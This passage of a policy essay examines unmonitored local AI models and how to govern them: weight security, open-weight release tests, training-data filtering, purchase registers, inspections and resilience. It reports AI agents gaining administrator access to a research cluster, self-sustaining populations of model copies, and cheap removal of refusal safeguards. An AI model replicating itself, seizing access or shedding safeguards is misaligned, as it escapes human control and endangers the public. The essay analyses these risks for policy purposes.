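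A self-supporting population of copies needs the most hardware in total, though not necessarily in one place. At the rental price assumed earlier, running 100 agents on an eight-chip server costs about $10 a day per agent, so cost alone would not prevent it. Existing tests cover parts of self-replication, but nobody has publicly documented a population that kept itself going. Barnett notes that some such systems might spread widely without being able to do large-scale harm. For a dangerous one, he cites a RAND report that considers measures as extreme as shutting down the global internet, but he doubts even these would be enough.

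### What people gain from running models unobserved

The same modest needs make local models useful for ordinary work. A doctor can use one to summarise patient notes without sending them to another company, and a lawyer can protect a client's files in the same way. A slow machine may not reduce quality much, since the medical scores hardly rose with longer runs. But those scores come from short and long runs of the same model, and a smaller or heavily compressed one could still give worse advice. The doctor and the lawyer also become responsible for securing the machine.

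Running models locally protects people's privacy from governments as well as companies. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries intrudes on users in a way that monitoring training runs does not. The questions people ask a model can reveal an illness, a legal problem or a political opinion.

A local model also keeps working when the connection fails, which matters on ships, in remote clinics and during cloud outages. *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*, by Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues, cites a study in which models with fewer than 20 billion parameters correctly answered 88.7% of everyday chat and reasoning queries. These were single questions, not long agent tasks. Dunnmon and colleagues want to send difficult queries to a data centre, which an isolated machine cannot do.

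Governments and companies also want independence from foreign suppliers. According to Lawfare, the US action against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 damaged users' trust worldwide, even though the government reversed it. The Japanese company Sakana has since advertised a model offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Rohozinski writes in *Sovereignty by Download* that the contest over access to AI also divides Washington from its allies. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that an agency can run OpenAI's open-weight models on isolated machines without negotiating a usage policy with the company.

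Some advocates of open weights have a commercial interest. Microsoft sells systems for running large models on customers' premises, and its website carries an open letter arguing that open weights give Americans "greater control over the technology they rely on" (Microsoft, 2026). Open weights provide only partial independence. A European ministry with K3 on its own server can keep using the model whatever the US or Chinese government decides, but it still needs foreign manufacturers for replacement chips and a developer willing to publish the next model.

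## Which measures would close the gaps, and at what cost?

Developers and governments have the most control over a model while the developer still holds every copy of its weights. They have less once the weights spread, and once a copy is running on a private machine, they can only limit the damage.

### Protecting closed weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the think tank RAND, lists 38 ways to steal a model and grades a developer's security by the strongest attacker it would probably stop.

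| Security level | Attacker | Approximate budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies, in routine operations | $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable of those agencies, in top-priority operations | $1 billion |

Developers reach the higher security levels by keeping the weights on fewer machines, giving fewer people access and restricting what can leave those machines. Anthropic's 2025 standard, which limits outgoing data, is aimed at attackers without state backing, or roughly level three. RAND's researchers judged that level five was out of reach in 2024 and would take years of work and help from governments. Since then, developers have also had to guard against AI agents already working inside their systems, such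 as those that gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster in July 2026.

Tighter security slows research, because staff can no longer copy a model to whichever machine is free. Even perfect security for the closed models already on sale would keep a given ability off private machines for only a few months, until open-weight models caught up. Securing unreleased models would delay this for longer, because they are further ahead of open-weight models.

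### Deciding whether to publish

A developer can estimate how dangerous others could make its model by modifying the model itself and testing the result. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes such a test on gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. Researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at creating biological threats and at hacking. The result still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of biological risk. The test covers only the modifications that OpenAI's staff thought of and could carry out in 2025, but the release is permanent, so others can try new ones later.

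Moonshot AI says it does not want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). But the developer of a closed model can monitor it and ban users, so a slightly weaker model without those controls may be more dangerous. The level of hacking ability this rule allows also rises with every closed release. Open-weight models are usually about three months behind anyway, so the rule probably doesn't restrict Moonshot much.

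Beijing may eventually decide whether the strongest open models are available abroad. Hsu, writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, says Chinese authorities have reportedly met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting overseas access to some advanced models, including unreleased ones. Such restrictions could reduce the supply of new weights more than any American rule, but they would not affect copies of K3 that people have already downloaded.

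### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A model can't easily use knowledge it never learned, so a developer can remove dangerous material from the training data. Developers rarely publish results with and without the removal, but Moonshot did for K3.1 Pro. It had noticed that the model got better at hacking during training, and traced this to security material in the general data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives scores. Moonshot removed both from the open release's training and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

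Moonshot then tested the models on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The agent had three attempts to take control of each program. Constantin (2026) reports the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |

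The score would have risen by 57 points from K3 to K3.1 Pro, but the removal took away 9.5 of them, or a sixth. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the released model would need four or five attempts to do as well as the version without the removal did in three. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so extra attempts would probably help less, but the obstacle is still small. Anyone who wanted the missing points could use DeepSeek's open model, which already scores higher.

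Hacking skill seems to come largely from learning to program. The Decoder suggests that K3 was weak at hacking because Moonshot had trained it on answers from Claude, and Anthropic blocks requests for advanced attacks. If so, K3's data had been filtered by accident, and more training on other tasks still raised the hacking score by 48 points. Removing the security material doesn't seem to have harmed ordinary coding much. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the released model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. But the removal may have hurt defenders, who use the same skills to find flaws and fix them.

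Filtering works better on facts. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities, and they still knew little about the subject after being retrained on 300 million tokens of such text. But they could use the missing facts when a prompt supplied them. No one has repeated the experiment at anything like K3's size, and 300 million tokens is a hundred-thousandth of the 30 trillion assumed earlier for K3's training.

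### Safeguards that survive modification

Developers also train most open models to refuse dangerous requests, but this training is easy to undo. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports, jointly with the House select committee on China, that a few thousand dollars' worth of computing can strip the safeguards from a leading Chinese model.

Researchers have tried to make such safeguards harder to remove. In a 2024 method called TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues simulated attempts to retrain the model during its training and adjusted the weights until those attempts failed. Qi and colleagues then found that small changes to the retraining set-up could defeat it. The developer has to anticipate every attack before release, because an attacker with the weights can keep trying until something works. So far no method has withstood a well-resourced attacker, but a safeguard that raised the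 cost of removal from thousands of dollars to millions would still stop most people.

### Checks at the point of sale

A government could require sellers to identify and register anyone who buys a machine able to run a strong model. Since memory determines which models fit, the rule would need a memory threshold, and every threshold has a drawback.

| Memory threshold | Ordinary buyers it would cover | What would still run below it |
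|---|---|---|
| 32 GB on a graphics card | Gamers and video editors | Qwen3.8-27B, on a 24 GB card |
| 128 GB | Programmers, engineers, robot makers | Qwen3.8-27B |
| 512 GB | Film studios, laboratories, companies with databases | K2.6, on four 256 GB Macs |
| 1 TB on AI chips | Mostly companies and public bodies | K3, on four 512 GB Macs |

Manufacturers ship more than ten million ordinary servers a year, many with over 512 GB of memory for databases. Suppose a rule covered only 200,000 buyers a year, of whom 100 intended serious harm. If sellers recognised 90 of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, they would report about 2,100 buyers to investigators, and 96% of them would be innocent. Even these detection rates are optimistic, because a seller can tell almost nothing from an order for a Mac Studio about how the buyer will use it.

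Privacy law might allow a register, but a broad one would be hard to defend in Europe. In 2014 the EU's highest court struck down a directive that made telecom companies store records of everyone's communications, partly because it covered people with no link to serious crime. A list of computer buyers is much less revealing, but it would raise the same question of proportionality. The EU's rules on chemicals that can be used to make explosives are narrower. They require sellers to report suspicious transactions within 24 hours and restrict public sales of the most dangerous substances. In the United States, businesses already have to report cash payments above $10,000 to the federal government. A shop that sold a $22,299 Mac Studio for cash would have to file a report, but the report would contain nothing about AI.

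A register of eight-chip servers would be more practical. By Epoch AI's figures, the data-centre chips not held by the five largest owners are equivalent to roughly 700,000 eight-H100 servers. Sellers of these servers usually know their buyers, and most buyers are organisations, so registration would cost little and affect few private individuals. The register would have to include resales, as car registration does, or old servers would drop out of it just as they became affordable. It would also provide a list of machines for the location checks and offline licences discussed earlier. It would still not cover Macs, gaming cards or Chinese-made chips sold inside China.

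### Declarations and inspections

States that want to check each other's isolated machines could borrow from arms control. Countries that accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) declare their nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors compare the declarations with what they find. Until the 1990s, inspectors mostly checked what states had declared, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme partly at a site they were already visiting. After the programme was discovered in 1991, the agency drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors access to more places, usually at 24 hours' notice. Declarations are therefore of limited use unless inspectors can also visit places where nothing has been declared.

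A right to demand inspections does little if nobody uses it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection almost anywhere in another member's territory, but no member did so in the 28 years to 2025. A government that makes such a demand has to accuse another publicly and may turn out to be wrong.

Nuclear inspectors also have physical advantages. Enriching uranium takes large, unusual factories and leaves particles that a swab can pick up years later. AI chips also come from a few factories, but an eight-chip server fits in an ordinary room and may show little sign of what it ran last year. The number of places to inspect is also a problem. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 inspections and similar visits a year, and the table shows how often that many visits would reach different kinds of site.

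| What inspectors visit | Number | Average time between visits |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres above 10 MW | 335–1,325 | 6 weeks to 5 months |
| Sites above 0.1 MW | 10,000–30,000 | 3 to 10 years |
| Eight-chip servers outside the five largest owners | about 700,000 | over 200 years |

Many of these servers share a building, so the last figure is too high, but even a tenth of it would be too long to deter anyone. The figure also counts only servers that inspectors know about. For small sites, intelligence and tips from employees would matter more than routine visits.

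Owners have reasons to refuse inspections. A ministry would not want foreign inspectors near a server that holds classified work, and the recognised nuclear powers do not open their weapons sites to the IAEA. If inspectors read only a signed report from the chips, the data would be protected, but they would still have to enter the building.

### Making society harder to harm

All of these measures leave some copies running, so some researchers would put more effort into limiting what the copies can do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want a broad set of defences and call resilience "the most neglected component today". *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) similarly argued that attempts to stop models from spreading are hard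 to enforce and leave society dependent on a few points of control.

Resilience measures work even when nobody has found the model. A bank that confirms large transfers by phone can stop a fraud whether the message came from a data centre or a gaming PC. A company that makes DNA to order can refuse a dangerous sequence, and a hospital that fixes a flaw in its software stops every attacker from using it.

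Because open models lag behind closed ones, defenders have some time to repair vulnerable systems. The House committees report that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which five months earlier had been considered too dangerous for general release. The comparison comes from an American competitor of Zhipu, though NIST also found Zhipu's model to be the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. If defenders repaired half of the remaining vulnerable systems every month, 3% would still be vulnerable after five months, compared with 56% if repairing half took six months.

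Many defenders are slow. According to the same report, attackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, using an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that American infrastructure operators are also adopting AI faster than they can protect against its risks, which gives attackers more targets.

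Resilience is expensive because it has to cover so many targets. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to it, but hospitals, water companies and small businesses would have to do much of the work themselves. Resilience also works better against fraud, where a bank can refund the customer, than against an epidemic, which no one can undo. For biological weapons, it therefore makes more sense to combine resilience with filtering and careful release decisions than to rely on it alone.

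### Restricting open weights, or competing with them

Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of the House committees, are mainly worried about American dependence on Chinese models. They compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace. They argue that models are harder to trace than equipment because anyone can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product.

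Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers, where one assistant handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so there was no sale to trace. The committees learned the details by asking the companies, which suggests that investigators can get good information from a cooperative business once they know which one to ask.

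*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the report's twelve recommendations. One is an AI bill of materials, a list of the models inside a product. Others would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and fund American open-weight alternatives. A hospital could use a bill of materials to see which models it had bought, but someone running K3 privately has no customer to give one to. The bans would reduce dependence on China where they apply, but they would do little about hidden copies, and companies would lose some of the cheapest capable models.

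Hsu opposes a general American ban on Chinese open models. He wants the United States and its allies to release their own, on a schedule companies can rely on. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes similar legislation that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. CEPA, a think tank, also argues against blocking access and prefers shared testing standards, incident reports and crisis hotlines between governments and laboratories.

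A ban would mostly affect people who obey it. A law firm or a clinic would stop using K3, while a criminal who already had the file could carry on. It would also have little effect abroad, where Chinese models are spreading quickly. The Jamestown Foundation notes that downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025. The argument against a ban is weaker for unpublished models, because a developer who holds back a dangerous model keeps it from criminals too. Hsu's alternative also has a drawback, because each strong American release would be one more model that anyone could run without being monitored.
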